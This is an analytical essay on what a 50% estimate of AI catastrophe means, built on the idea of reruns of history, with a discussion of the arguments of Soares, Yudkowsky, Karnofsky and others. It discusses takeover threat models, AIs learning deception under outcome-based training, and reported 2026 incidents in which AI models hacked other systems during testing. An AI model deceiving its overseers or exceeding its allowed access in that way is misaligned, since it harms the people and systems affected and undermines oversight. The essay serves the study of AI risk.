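# Overdetermined and Coin-Flip Doom: Two Meanings of a 50% Estimate of AI Catastrophe

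## One percentage, two situations

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People who give these figures don't all have the same event in mind. In the essay *varieties of doom*, the writer recalls sometimes giving a figure of 12% in private, with the caveat that "doom" seemed nebulous and combined several concepts. Even if everyone agreed on the event, the percentage would still be ambiguous. One person may say 50% because she believes the outcome depends on chance events still to come, while another may say it because she believes existing facts have almost settled the outcome, but she can't tell which way.

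In a comment on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates that used survey answers to estimate a risk of about 1.6% of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a reader imagined two survey respondents who both put p(doom) at 50%. One is certain how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get AI systems to do what people want, and thinks survival depends on an actual coin flip in 2040. The other is unsure how hard alignment is. She gives even odds to a world where it is very easy and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, and a world where it is very hard and that chance is 1%. Her 50% is the average of a 1% risk of doom in the first world and a 99% risk in the second.

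The coin-flip respondent and the two-worlds respondent would accept the same odds on a bet about doom (ignoring the difficulty of collecting), so no single bet of that kind could distinguish them. But they expect evidence to affect their estimates differently. The two-worlds respondent thinks her estimate would jump to 1% or 99% if she learned how hard alignment is, so she has reason to pay for research to find out. The coin-flip respondent thinks he already knows how hard it is, so nothing anyone learns about the difficulty before 2040 will change his estimate.

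Both respondents report a credence, a degree of belief that reflects what the person doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard account before turning to its rivals. On that account, a person's credences are numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability, and the person revises them as evidence comes in. The objects of belief are sets of "possible worlds", meaning ways the world could be. A person can therefore have a 50% credence in something already settled, such as a coin under somebody's hand having landed heads. To tell the two respondents apart, we have to ask about something besides their credence in doom.

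### Reruns

A rerun is an imagined replay of history from a stated moment, called the branch point. The large-scale facts at that moment are the same, but small physical details are different. For example, some air molecules start in slightly different positions, or a neuron fires a millisecond late. These small differences grow until, after a few weeks, they have changed the weather, and later perhaps an illness, a meeting or the result of a close vote.

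The per-world chance of catastrophe is the share of many reruns from the same branch point that would end in catastrophe, given the actual facts about the world, known or unknown. The two-worlds respondent doesn't know how hard alignment is, but it has some actual difficulty, which is the same in every rerun. On her view, the per-world chance is therefore either 1% or 99%. On the coin-flip respondent's view, it is 50%.

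When the per-world chance of catastrophe is close to 0% or 100%, the outcome is nearly fixed, whether or not anyone knows which it will be. This report calls the outcome a coin flip when the chance is well away from both, even if one result is somewhat more likely than the other.

These claims have no definite meaning until someone states the branch point, the moment at which the reruns start. If the reruns start a minute before the end of a catastrophe already under way, practically all of them will finish the same way. If they start in 1900, different people will be born, and the reruns might have little in common by the time anyone builds an AI. People disagree about where between those extremes the outcome stops being open.

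One must also specify what stays fixed across reruns, which is easier to forget. If how the coin lands in 2040 is fixed, every possible world has a per-world chance of exactly 0% or 100%, and the coin-flip respondent is misclassified as someone who thinks the outcome is fully fixed. If instead the difficulty of alignment varies between reruns, half the reruns come out easy and half hard, the per-world chance is 50% for everybody, and the two-worlds respondent can't be distinguished from the coin-flip respondent. The reader who invented the pair noted that the possible worlds for an ordinary coin can likewise be sorted into those where heads is certain and those where it is impossible, or into groups that all have a 50% chance of heads. Probability theory allows either sorting, so the choice has to depend on the question one wants to answer.

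For AI, a sensible list would hold fixed the laws of physics, the mathematics of machine learning, the actual difficulty of alignment, and the people, institutions and technology in place at the branch point. Thermal noise, quantum events and their consequences would vary across reruns. Later human decisions could also vary, but only to the extent that these small differences affect them. A chief executive who would make the same choice regardless of mood or other minor circumstances would make it in every rerun.

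Much of the discussion of reruns uses the vocabulary of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds reading of that theory, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own parallel history. These histories are called Everett branches, after the physicist Hugh Everett, and the branches that descend from a given moment offer a physical picture of reruns from that moment. (Their "share" is measured by the weight quantum theory gives each branch, its squared amplitude, rather than by counting branches.) But the idea of a rerun doesn't require belief in many worlds. A weather forecaster can run the same simulation fifty times from slightly different starting measurements, and report that rain fell in forty of them, without assuming that parallel histories exist. Reruns make sense even in a single deterministic universe, provided one can say which small variations in the starting details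 to consider and how to weight them.

A person can put humanity's chance of survival at 50% and still think it quite likely that humanity dies in nearly every Everett branch that starts from today, so it is a mistake to read the estimate as the share of branches in which humanity survives. Suppose someone is about to run a long calculation and suspects a bug in the program. She might put the chance of a wrong answer at 50% because she doesn't know whether the bug is there. If it is, the computer returns the same wrong answer in practically every branch that descends from the moment she presses the key, with exceptions such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If it isn't, practically every branch gets the right answer.

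### The average and the spread

Write θ (theta) for the per-world chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows θ, so a person has credences about its possible values. The stated probability p is the average of θ over the worlds the person thinks possible, each counting in proportion to its credence:

p = E[θ]

An average throws away the spread, and the spread is where the two respondents differ. Its usual measure is the variance, Var(θ), the average squared distance of θ from p. Dividing the variance by the largest value it could have for that p gives the rerun correlation, written ρ (rho):

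ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

The maximum, p(1 − p), occurs when θ is exactly 0 or 1 in every possible world. So ρ ranges from 0, when θ is the same in every world the person considers, to 1, when each world has only one possible ending.

It is also a correlation in the ordinary statistical sense. Suppose we rerun the same world twice from the same branch point and score each run 1 for catastrophe and 0 for survival. Given θ, the runs are independent, so the chance that both end in catastrophe is θ², which averages to E[θ²] over worlds. If the runs were unrelated, that chance would be p². The difference, E[θ²] − p², equals Var(θ) and is the covariance of the two scores. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so their correlation is Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)]. Statisticians call this an intraclass correlation and also use it to measure how closely siblings resemble one another.

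If a person could watch one rerun and saw it end in catastrophe, her credence that a second would end the same way should go from p to p + ρ(1 − p). She would learn nothing about the second run if ρ were 0, and would be certain that it would also end in catastrophe if ρ were 1.

Here are three people whose p(doom) is 50%, so that p(1 − p) = 0.25 for each.

| Belief about θ | Var(θ) | ρ | Credence that a second rerun ends in catastrophe, after one has |
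|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every possible world | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 27% or 73%, equally likely | 0.23² = 0.0529 | about 0.21 | about 61% |
| 1% or 99%, equally likely | 0.49² = 0.2401 | about 0.96 | about 98% |

The top row is the coin-flip respondent and the bottom row is the two-worlds respondent. The 27% and 73% come from another reader of Bates's essay, who couldn't see how an even split between those values differed from an even split between 1% and 99%, since both average 50%. One difference is the correlation between reruns. A person who splits her credence between 27% and 73% thinks some fact about the world matters and would like to know it. But even after learning it, she would still be quite uncertain about the outcome, and a single rerun would be a poor guide to the next.

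One can put a number on how open. The total uncertainty about the outcome splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Var(θ) is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which world we are in. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the uncertainty that comes from chance within that world, and it would remain even if we learned every fact on the fixed list. For the 27%-or-73% belief, the two terms are 0.0529 and 0.1971, so nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty would remain. For the 1%-or-99% belief, they are 0.2401 and 0.0099, so about 4% would remain.

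With a later branch point, more of history counts as fixed, so uncertainty in the same equation can move only from the chance term to the ignorance term. For a person with a given set of beliefs, ρ therefore stays level or rises as the branch point moves later, and it reaches 1 once the outcome has occurred. For the coin-flip respondent, ρ stays at 0 until the toss in 2040 and then jumps to 1. Two people who disagree about whether the future is "already decided" may have different branch points in mind.

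Uncertainty about θ is not enough to produce a high ρ. If a person spreads her credence evenly over every value of θ from 0% to 100%, Var(θ) is 1/12 and ρ is only 1/3. She shares the two-worlds respondent's uncertainty about θ, but that doesn't necessarily make her closer to that respondent than to the coin-flip respondent. To reach a ρ of 0.96, she would have to be confident that θ is close to either 0% or 100%.

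Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity, and that distinction is easy to confuse with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prospect risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The standard illustration is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Many experimental subjects prefer to bet on red rather than blue. If one puts each marble back after drawing it, repeated draws behave like reruns. For red, θ is one third and ρ is 0. For blue, someone who thinks every count from 0 to 60 equally likely also has a p of one third, but ρ is about 0.17. The bet on blue is thoroughly ambiguous because θ is unknown, but its result is far from fixed, since a nearly fixed outcome also requires θ to be close to 0 or 1.

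ρ also doesn't measure how much evidence supports an estimate. The encyclopedia distinguishes the weight of evidence, or how much there is, from its balance, or which way it leans. A researcher with a decade of relevant results might find that they support "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard" equally, and so have a ρ near 1 despite having plenty of evidence. A newcomer with almost no evidence might think that wars, elections and the moods of a few executives will decide everything, and have a ρ near 0. So when people add "but I'm very unsure" to a p(doom) of 50%, the remark doesn't show which of the two situations they think they are in.

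### Two uses of "overdetermined"

In the older philosophical sense, an event is overdetermined if several causes were present and any one of them would have been enough, as when two people independently set fire to the same house. People who argue about AI now use the word for at least two different beliefs.

"Doom is overdetermined" usually means that the speaker's p(doom) is close to 100%, but people can still disagree about what else it implies. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter with a p(doom) above 99% used the word alongside a list of reasons. Another commenter, Iacono, took this to mean that each reason would ensure doom on its own, which seemed far from obvious to Iacono. The reply was that the world was already headed for doom in, say, 2010, and would have been even if particular AI companies had never existed. In this sense, doom is overdetermined if history would almost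 always end in it when rerun with small changes. That could be true because several causes are each sufficient, or because a single cause is too strong for small changes to prevent the outcome.

"The outcome is overdetermined, but we do not know which way" is a different belief, and it is compatible with a p(doom) of 50%. The two-worlds respondent, who holds this belief, expects nearly all reruns to have the same outcome and would not be surprised if that outcome were survival. The belief is also compatible with other values of p(doom). For example, someone who gives 90% credence to a world with a 0.1% chance of doom, and 10% to a world with a 99.1% chance, has a p(doom) of 10% and a ρ of 0.98.

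Anyone who is nearly certain of doom must also think the outcome is probably nearly fixed, but the reverse does not hold. A p(doom) of 99% leaves little room for coin-flip worlds. The average chance of survival is then 1%, so a person can give at most 10% credence to worlds where survival has at least a 10% chance. But the statement that the outcome is probably nearly fixed is neutral between doom and survival, and a listener who infers from it that doom is nearly certain will mistake it for despair.

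A low ρ indicates an open outcome only when p is somewhere in the middle. Someone who thinks θ is 99% in every possible world has a ρ of 0, the same as the coin-flip respondent, because she would learn nothing from one rerun about the next. But nearly all the reruns she imagines end in catastrophe.

People also call choices overdetermined. *varieties of doom* describes and rejects the idea that a p(doom) above 10% makes a person a "doomer" because the right actions on AI are overdetermined at that level. Here the word means that many different estimates would justify the same policy, so a person could accept the idea and still think the outcome is as open as a coin toss.

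## The case that the outcome is nearly fixed and we do not know which way

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In a 2024 online exchange, he wrote that the outcome is "probably physically overdetermined one way or another", and that we aren't yet sure which way.

Soares gave two examples of what we don't know: how sensitive the population is to argument, and how sensibly governments would respond if public opinion shifted. The difficulty of alignment is also unknown, but it is the same in every rerun. Public opinion is less obviously fixed because it depends on millions of small accidents, but those mostly cancel out. One person is too tired to read an article about AI risk and another picks it up in a waiting room, so the share of the population that finds it convincing barely changes.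 The argument is weakest for governments, because a decision to halt AI development could rest with a handful of officials. The outcome is nearly fixed only if most of the people who might plausibly hold those offices would make the same choice.

Facts like these could already determine the outcome, and someone who doesn't know them could still put the chance of catastrophe near 50%. Suppose humanity survives if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, humanity survives only if the public listens to warnings and governments then act on public opinion. Someone who treats all three conditions as fixed but unknown might give 30% credence to alignment being easy, 50% to the public listening, and, if it does, 60% to governments acting. Her credence in survival is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.51.

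Soares is the clearest proponent of this view, but he puts the chance of catastrophe far above 50%, and in print he argues mostly that catastrophe is likely.

### Many routes to failure

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. The figure covers only misaligned AI, not misuse. He thinks survival is a small target, and he listed what would have to go right for humanity to hit it. Some people had taken him to think that catastrophe was the small target.

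There must be a way to use early AGI to prevent the world from being destroyed. A leading developer must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out without governments interfering. Alignment researchers must be central to how that developer builds AGI. They must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, managers must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, staff must notice warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology.

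If survival requires all of these, one failure is enough for catastrophe, which is why Soares calls ruin disjunctive (it has the form "A or B or C"). He adds that some items can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries.

Several sufficient causes can make an outcome robust even when each cause is fragile. Suppose four things are going wrong in the actual world, each enough to cause catastrophe, and small accidents would fix any given one in 10% of reruns. A cautious engineer might get promoted, for example, or an embarrassing memo might reach a newspaper. Humanity would survive in 10% of reruns if there were only one problem, but in one in 10,000 if there were four and the accidents were independent.

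Catastrophe could still happen if alignment were solved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the misuse of aligned AGI as a separate catastrophic risk, along with harms that accumulate. A society might also prevent misuse for years and then suffer it once the technology or the institutions change. Protecting against one risk can also increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some risks are reasons to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while the risk that a few people gain too much power is a reason to distribute AI widely. A political accident that led a country to tighten control might therefore prevent one catastrophe but make the other more likely.

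Soares assumes in his list that a misaligned AGI would win a conflict with humanity, and a commenter called titotal objected that he hadn't stated this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, so engineers who aim for it deliberately should be able to do far better. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Go is a closed game with simple rules, and Bensinger called the example a strong hint rather than a proof. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this step disjunctive too. It lists many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them would be enough for an AI to quickly outperform humans at science and engineering.

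### What a long list can prove

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* rightly objects that one can split any event into as many necessary steps, or as many sufficient causes, as one likes. Ten conditions that each have a 99% chance, given the others, will all hold about 90% of the time, so a long list proves little until someone defends the probabilities. The essay rates some of Soares's conditions as very likely, including a more than 95% chance that a workable way to use early AGI exists, given the other conditions.

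The essay then treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things to happen. For a single AGI project to cause it, the AI must have goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its developers must fail to align it (25%), they must let it access real-world resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and their product is 5.25%. Much more pessimistic estimates of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give less than 50%.

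But there will probably be many AGI projects, and humanity has to survive them all, so the essay's overall p(doom) is about 25%. If fifty projects each carried an independent 5.25% risk, catastrophe would occur in 93% of reruns. The essay's total is lower because developers should improve with practice and with help from aligned AIs, and because the projects' outcomes are highly correlated. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the risk per project falls fast enough, and splitting the event differently can't settle that.

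Correlation is also a problem for Soares's list. MIRI researchers often accuse others of the "multiple-stage fallacy", which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each a middling probability, without accounting for the way success at one stage should raise the probability of success at the next. Soares asked whether he was making the same mistake about survival, since a civilisation that can do one difficult thing on his list can probably do others. He accepted that it can, and agreed that however many problems he listed, his credence in survival could not fall below his credence that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

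He replied that humanity's competence looks very low. He cited the US government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing, as evidence that a warning from AI would not make people respond sensibly. "You shake the world, and it winds up in some even stranger state," he wrote. One pandemic is weak evidence about how governments would handle AI. But if he is right that shocks rarely make the world more competent, the small shocks that distinguish one rerun from another won't either.

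Correlation between the conditions for survival weakens the case for near-certain doom, but it also strengthens the case that the outcome is nearly fixed. Suppose survival needs ten things to go right, and someone thinks humanity is equally likely to be competent, which gives each a 99% chance, or incompetent, which gives each a 50% chance. If she averaged those chances and treated the ten conditions as independent, she would give each condition a 74.5% chance and survival about 5%. But humanity survives in 90% of reruns if it is competent and in 0.1% if it isn't, so the correct chance of survival is about 45%, and her p(doom) should be 55% rather than 95%. Her rerun correlation is about 0.82, because humanity is equally competent in every rerun.

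### Predictable endings

Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". Steven Adler explains in his review that a hard call is a prediction that small variations in the world could overturn. Examples are when someone will build superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task), how they will build it, and how it would kill people. An easy call is a prediction about where a system ends up, whatever path it takes.

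Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of the book's examples of predictable outcomes with unpredictable details. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. The book's online *Resources for Part II* makes the same point about its extinction story. The exact sequence of events is very unlikely, though each step may be plausible, but the ending can still be predictable because many sequences lead to it.

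A lottery ticket loses because nearly all draws are losing draws, but in the chess example, Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, wins because it corrects for whatever its opponent does. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* notes that predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. If its human opponent makes a different tenth move, Stockfish changes its reply and still wins.

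The argument about AI needs both mechanisms. Nobody can say exactly what goals training would give a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for ice cream. Evolution explains why people like fat and sugar, but hardly anyone could have predicted that people would like them frozen. They claim that whichever unintended goals emerge, a world without thriving humans would serve those goals best, so nearly every set of goals that training might produce leads to catastrophe. The superintelligence would then pursue its goals as Stockfish pursues checkmate, adjusting to any accident that got in its way.

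The pessimism comes from the claim about a superintelligence's goals, not from the chess comparison. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would correct for accidents just as well, and survival would then be easy to predict. Someone unsure of the claim about goals could conclude only that the outcome will be nearly fixed once a superintelligence exists.

The book's easy call is also conditional on someone building superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a MIRI alignment researcher stresses that whether humanity will build it soon is not an easy call, and describes the position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". A reader who accepts the whole book could still think the outcome is a coin flip if a treaty to stop the research might pass or fail by one vote. To conclude that the outcome is nearly fixed, the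 reader would also need to accept Soares's claim that the responses of the public and of governments are largely settled.

### The optimistic mirror image

If alignment is easy enough, almost every rerun of history would turn out well, even if companies were reckless and governments slow. An optimist can also argue that there are many ways for humanity to survive.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose review of the book prompted the MIRI researcher's essay, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AI capable of taking over. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that the usual training would align it well enough. If that failed, he gave a 70% chance that better alignment methods would work in time, then a 60% chance that people would catch dangerous AIs and shut them down, and finally a 20% chance that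 AI would be unable to defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. This argument has the same structure as Soares's, except that any one of the listed events is enough for survival rather than for catastrophe.

Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is a credence, not an estimate of the share of reruns that would end badly. His 70% for the usual training is largely a guess about how machine learning works, and if that guess is right, it is right in nearly every rerun.

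This list of safeguards has the same weakness as Soares's list of requirements. The MIRI researcher replied that Bentham's Bulldog had counted some evidence twice, once for the usual training and again for better methods, even though the later stage assumes that the usual training has failed. The five stages also omit other routes to catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment and misuse, though Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a separate 8%. The researcher also showed that anyone can use stages to reach a frightening number. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance of catastrophe over the century is 63%.

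*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four routes to survival. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AIs are built anyway, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any AIs whose goals would. A scientific barrier would hold in every rerun, while a ban could depend on who won an election. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are considering alignment failures over thousands of years. A route that works for the first decade might therefore not be enough.

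Someone who finds Soares and Bentham's Bulldog equally credible, and so averages their estimates of "above 90%" and 2.6%, will have a p(doom) between 46% and 51%. Like the two-worlds respondent, she can hold that estimate without believing that the outcome is a coin flip.

### Fixed outcomes and effort

Someone suggested to Soares that work on AI safety can seem pointless if nearly every rerun ends the same way. He asked in reply whether a person in a fully deterministic universe, who didn't know if that universe would live or die, should give up merely because the answer was determined.

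Suppose a loaded lorry is about to cross a bridge that is too weak for it. The bridge would collapse in every rerun, because small differences such as the wind or how well the driver slept wouldn't be enough to prevent it. But if the crew first took three tonnes off the lorry, the bridge might hold in every rerun.

In a simple model from an article on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that each problem has a threshold, D. Spending D resources solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. For AI, let D be the unknown difficulty of avoiding catastrophe and E the effort humanity puts into avoiding it. Humanity survives exactly when E is at least D.

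Suppose E is about 100 units on humanity's present course. Small accidents, such as a researcher's illness or a late grant, move it between 98 and 102 across reruns. D is the same in every rerun, but nobody knows its value. Someone gives 45% credence to D being 40, 10% to 110 and 45% to 400. The table shows what she expects on the present course and with 20 more units of effort.

| Difficulty D | Credence | Present effort (98 to 102) | 20 more units (118 to 122) |
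|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | Survival in every rerun | Survival in every rerun |
| 110 | 10% | Catastrophe in every rerun | Survival in every rerun |
| 400 | 45% | Catastrophe in every rerun | Catastrophe in every rerun |
| **Credence in survival** | | **45%** | **55%** |

The rerun correlation is 1 at both levels of effort because each possible world has only one ending. The extra effort still raises her credence in survival by ten percentage points, and if D is 110, it changes the ending of every rerun. The 20 units of extra effort are much larger than the accidental differences between reruns. They come from a decision, and if people have good reasons for that decision, they will make it in nearly every rerun, so it is one of the facts that fix the outcome.

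The value of extra effort equals the probability we assign to D lying between the old effort and the new. Someone certain that D was 110 would expect the 20 units to raise the chance of survival from 0% to 100%. If she spread her credence evenly over every difficulty from 0 to 1,000, the same 20 units would add two percentage points. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that the less certain we are about how much effort a problem needs, the less likely we should think our own contribution is to make the difference. That is right when the best guess for D is just above the old effort, but not when it is far higher. Someone certain that D was 400 would give the 20 units no value, and some doubt about D would lead her to give them a little.

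When we don't know D, the model's sudden step from failure to success also becomes a smooth curve, as Cotton-Barratt noted in the Global Priorities Project version of the article. For one particular distribution of credence over D, that curve is the S-shaped logistic.

In the world Soares describes, humanity may have to clear several thresholds rather than one, because alignment, politics and the management of AI companies each pose their own difficulty. If humanity is falling short on both alignment and politics, and success at one can't make up for failure at the other, then solving alignment alone would not change the outcome of any rerun, but enough work on both would change the outcome of all of them.

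## The case that the outcome could still go either way

When the difficulties were 40, 110 and 400 and accidents moved humanity's effort by only two units, no accident could change the outcome. People who think the outcome is still open would say accidents matter far more. If effort still averaged 100 but had a standard deviation of 20 across reruns, humanity would overcome a difficulty of 110 in about 31% of reruns instead of none.

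Larger accidents alone would not make the outcome a coin flip. Humanity would still survive nearly every rerun if the difficulty were 40, and almost none if it were 400. The person who gave those three difficulties 45%, 10% and 45% credence would still have a rerun correlation of about 0.91. To think the outcome is open, she must also think the difficulty is probably close to the effort humanity will make. If she thought 90, 100 and 110 equally likely, her rerun correlation would be only about 0.10.

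David Matolcsi, who argued against Soares in a 2024 exchange, claimed that chance events have a large effect on the outcome. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that even a modest effort might be enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Events that could tip the balance

Soares suggested that if humanity is on course to die, the Everett branches in which the same people survive might be an astronomically small share of all branches. Matolcsi found this hard to believe for branches that split off five years before the end, writing that "the world feels more chaotic than that."

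For example, he said that someone might attack Taiwan with nuclear weapons, which would halt the development of advanced chips. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch about designer babies and legalise the experiments, and they might work. The hope is presumably that unusually gifted people would solve alignment. These events don't depend on the facts of computer science, so they could happen even if alignment is very hard. For catastrophe to be nearly certain, events like these would have to fail to prevent it in almost every rerun.

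If there were twenty independent ways out, each enough to save humanity and each occurring in 1% of reruns, humanity would survive in 18% of reruns. If each occurred in 0.01%, it would survive in 0.2%. Matolcsi therefore has a strong argument that the chance of survival isn't astronomically small, but a much weaker one that it's a coin flip. He didn't need a coin flip for his purposes. He told Soares that he could just say the chance was one in a billion, which would still leave the outcome nearly fixed.

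Neither of his examples would be enough to save humanity on its own, either. A war over Taiwan would delay AI without aligning it. Designer babies would need about twenty years to become researchers, so they would help only in reruns where something else had held AI back for that long. If each had a 1% chance and the two were independent, both would happen in one rerun in 10,000.

If history is as chaotic as Matolcsi thinks, accidents could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. For example, a war over Taiwan might lead governments to hand weapons and intelligence work to AI systems they would otherwise have spent years testing.

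Soares agreed that small changes have much more influence the earlier they happen. He said he didn't know whether the points of no return come weeks, months or years before the end. So part of the disagreement is about when the outcome becomes fixed, and Matolcsi's five years may fall before or after that point.

### Luck and a modest effort

Karnofsky was answering Yudkowsky, who had used "dignity" for how seriously humanity tries to survive. Karnofsky imagined a future with very little of it. The community working on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI gains almost no size or influence after 2023, and its researchers have no highly surprising insights. He still gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. (He set other AI risks aside.)

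His story starts with AIs of roughly human ability. He thought that making these safe might be trivial or extremely hard. If it is fairly easy, simple measures could work, such as training some AIs to find flaws in others, having developers attack their own models in search of bad behaviour, or using a model's internal states to train it against dishonesty.

Developers would then have large numbers of safe AIs before anyone built much more dangerous ones. The safe AIs could do alignment research, look for evidence of danger and fix weaknesses in computer security. One cheap, widely used alignment method might be enough, or one demonstration of danger that persuaded governments to restrict AI development, so the safe AIs wouldn't have to keep up with more capable systems forever.

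Karnofsky considered three objections. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly. It might develop ambitious, misaligned goals even at human-level ability. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He thought each objection was plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one being right meant catastrophe, humanity would have a 22% chance of survival.

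But that 22%, like Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, would be mostly a credence rather than a share of reruns, because the first two objections are largely about how machine learning works. Karnofsky wrote that humanity could be doomed even if safety work goes as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if it goes terribly. That view spreads credence across a wide range of possible difficulties, with some in the middle, where effort and accidents could change the outcome.

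Some of the luck in Karnofsky's story does depend on people. He thought training would be safer if supervisors checked each step of an AI's work than if they rewarded it for results, because an AI can learn to get results by deception. A company's head of research could choose either. But he also expected rewards for results to make AIs more powerful, and guessed that developers would use them more. In 2023 the best models had only a little training of this kind, and every leading developer has since added a great deal. Competitors who all make the same choice for the same commercial reason would probably make it in most reruns too.

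A commenter objected that luck was the wrong thing to hope for. Inventors of revolutionary technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the long-term effects, and the commenter thought a good outcome would require radically improving how humanity handles technology, rather than just avoiding disaster. Karnofsky thought successful projects usually look like "dumpster fires" up close. His examples were that smallpox was eradicated and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in tests. Smallpox is the better example because the long eradication campaign could absorb many local failures, while the nuclear record might reflect either a robust system or luck.

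### Which kinds of uncertainty leave the outcome open

Chaos makes the details of history unpredictable, but the outcome is open only if it depends on those details. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when things happen. This makes the arrival date of dangerous AI, for example, hard to forecast. But the rate of acceleration could be almost the same in every rerun of history and merely hard to measure, in which case the date would hardly vary.

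The same goes for the difficulty of alignment and the balance between attack and defence. The chance of catastrophe in a given world can be middling only if something that varies between reruns has a large effect on the outcome.

A decision made by a few people can go either way because the chance influences on them don't average out. For example, nine officials might vote on whether to halt AI development. If each independently had a 55% chance of voting yes, depending on mood, the morning's news and whoever spoke to them last, a majority would vote yes in about 62% of reruns. With 10,001 such voters, a majority would vote yes practically every time.

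However, the outcome of a close vote can still be fixed in advance. If five officials are firmly in favour and four are firmly against, the result is five to four in every rerun. The result is a coin flip only if small accidents could change an official's mind or change who holds the office.

A close race between developers can also leave the outcome open. If a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one, and accidents give each developer's finishing date a standard deviation of two months, the careful one wins in about 86% of reruns. With a standard deviation of two weeks, it wins practically always. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so accidents of a month or two could plausibly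 change the order. But the order matters only if the careful developer's extra care is enough to prevent catastrophe. If no current method can align a superintelligence, as Soares and Yudkowsky believe, catastrophe follows whichever developer finishes first.

The public alarm about AI in the summer of 2026 seems to have had both robust and fragile causes. In September, the host of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* asked his guests whether the alarm had been inevitable or a matter of chance. One guest, the writer Jasmine Sun, described people already angry about data centres coming together with people worried about misaligned AI. Those worried about misalignment had gained a much larger audience after a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing.

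That incident was probably not a fluke. MacRumors (2026) reported that by early August, Anthropic had found that its model Claude had done something similar, and Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. If three developers had such incidents, similar ones would probably occur in most reruns from the start of the year. The political response looks less certain. Sun hadn't been sure the two groups would ever unite, because many on the left distrusted AI safety researchers. She thought Senator Bernie Sanders had probably done more than anybody to change that. Another senator might have taken his place, but one person's choices could at least differ between reruns.

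### How experts judge close calls

Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to see how often it ends in nuclear war. People still have opinions about how likely war was, and psychologists have studied how they form those opinions.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked experts on world politics about close calls, in which a small change would have sent history in a very different direction. They also measured how strongly each expert believed in a "covering law", a general rule that explains many historical events, and how much the expert liked explanations that settle a question. Experts who scored high on both were more likely to deny that a small change could have altered an outcome they thought they had already explained.

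Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments, including one on the Cuban missile crisis. Experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at each point from 16 to 29 October 1962. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Some experts judged all the violent endings together, while others considered narrower kinds separately. Dividing up the violent endings made them seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities could then add up to more than 100%.

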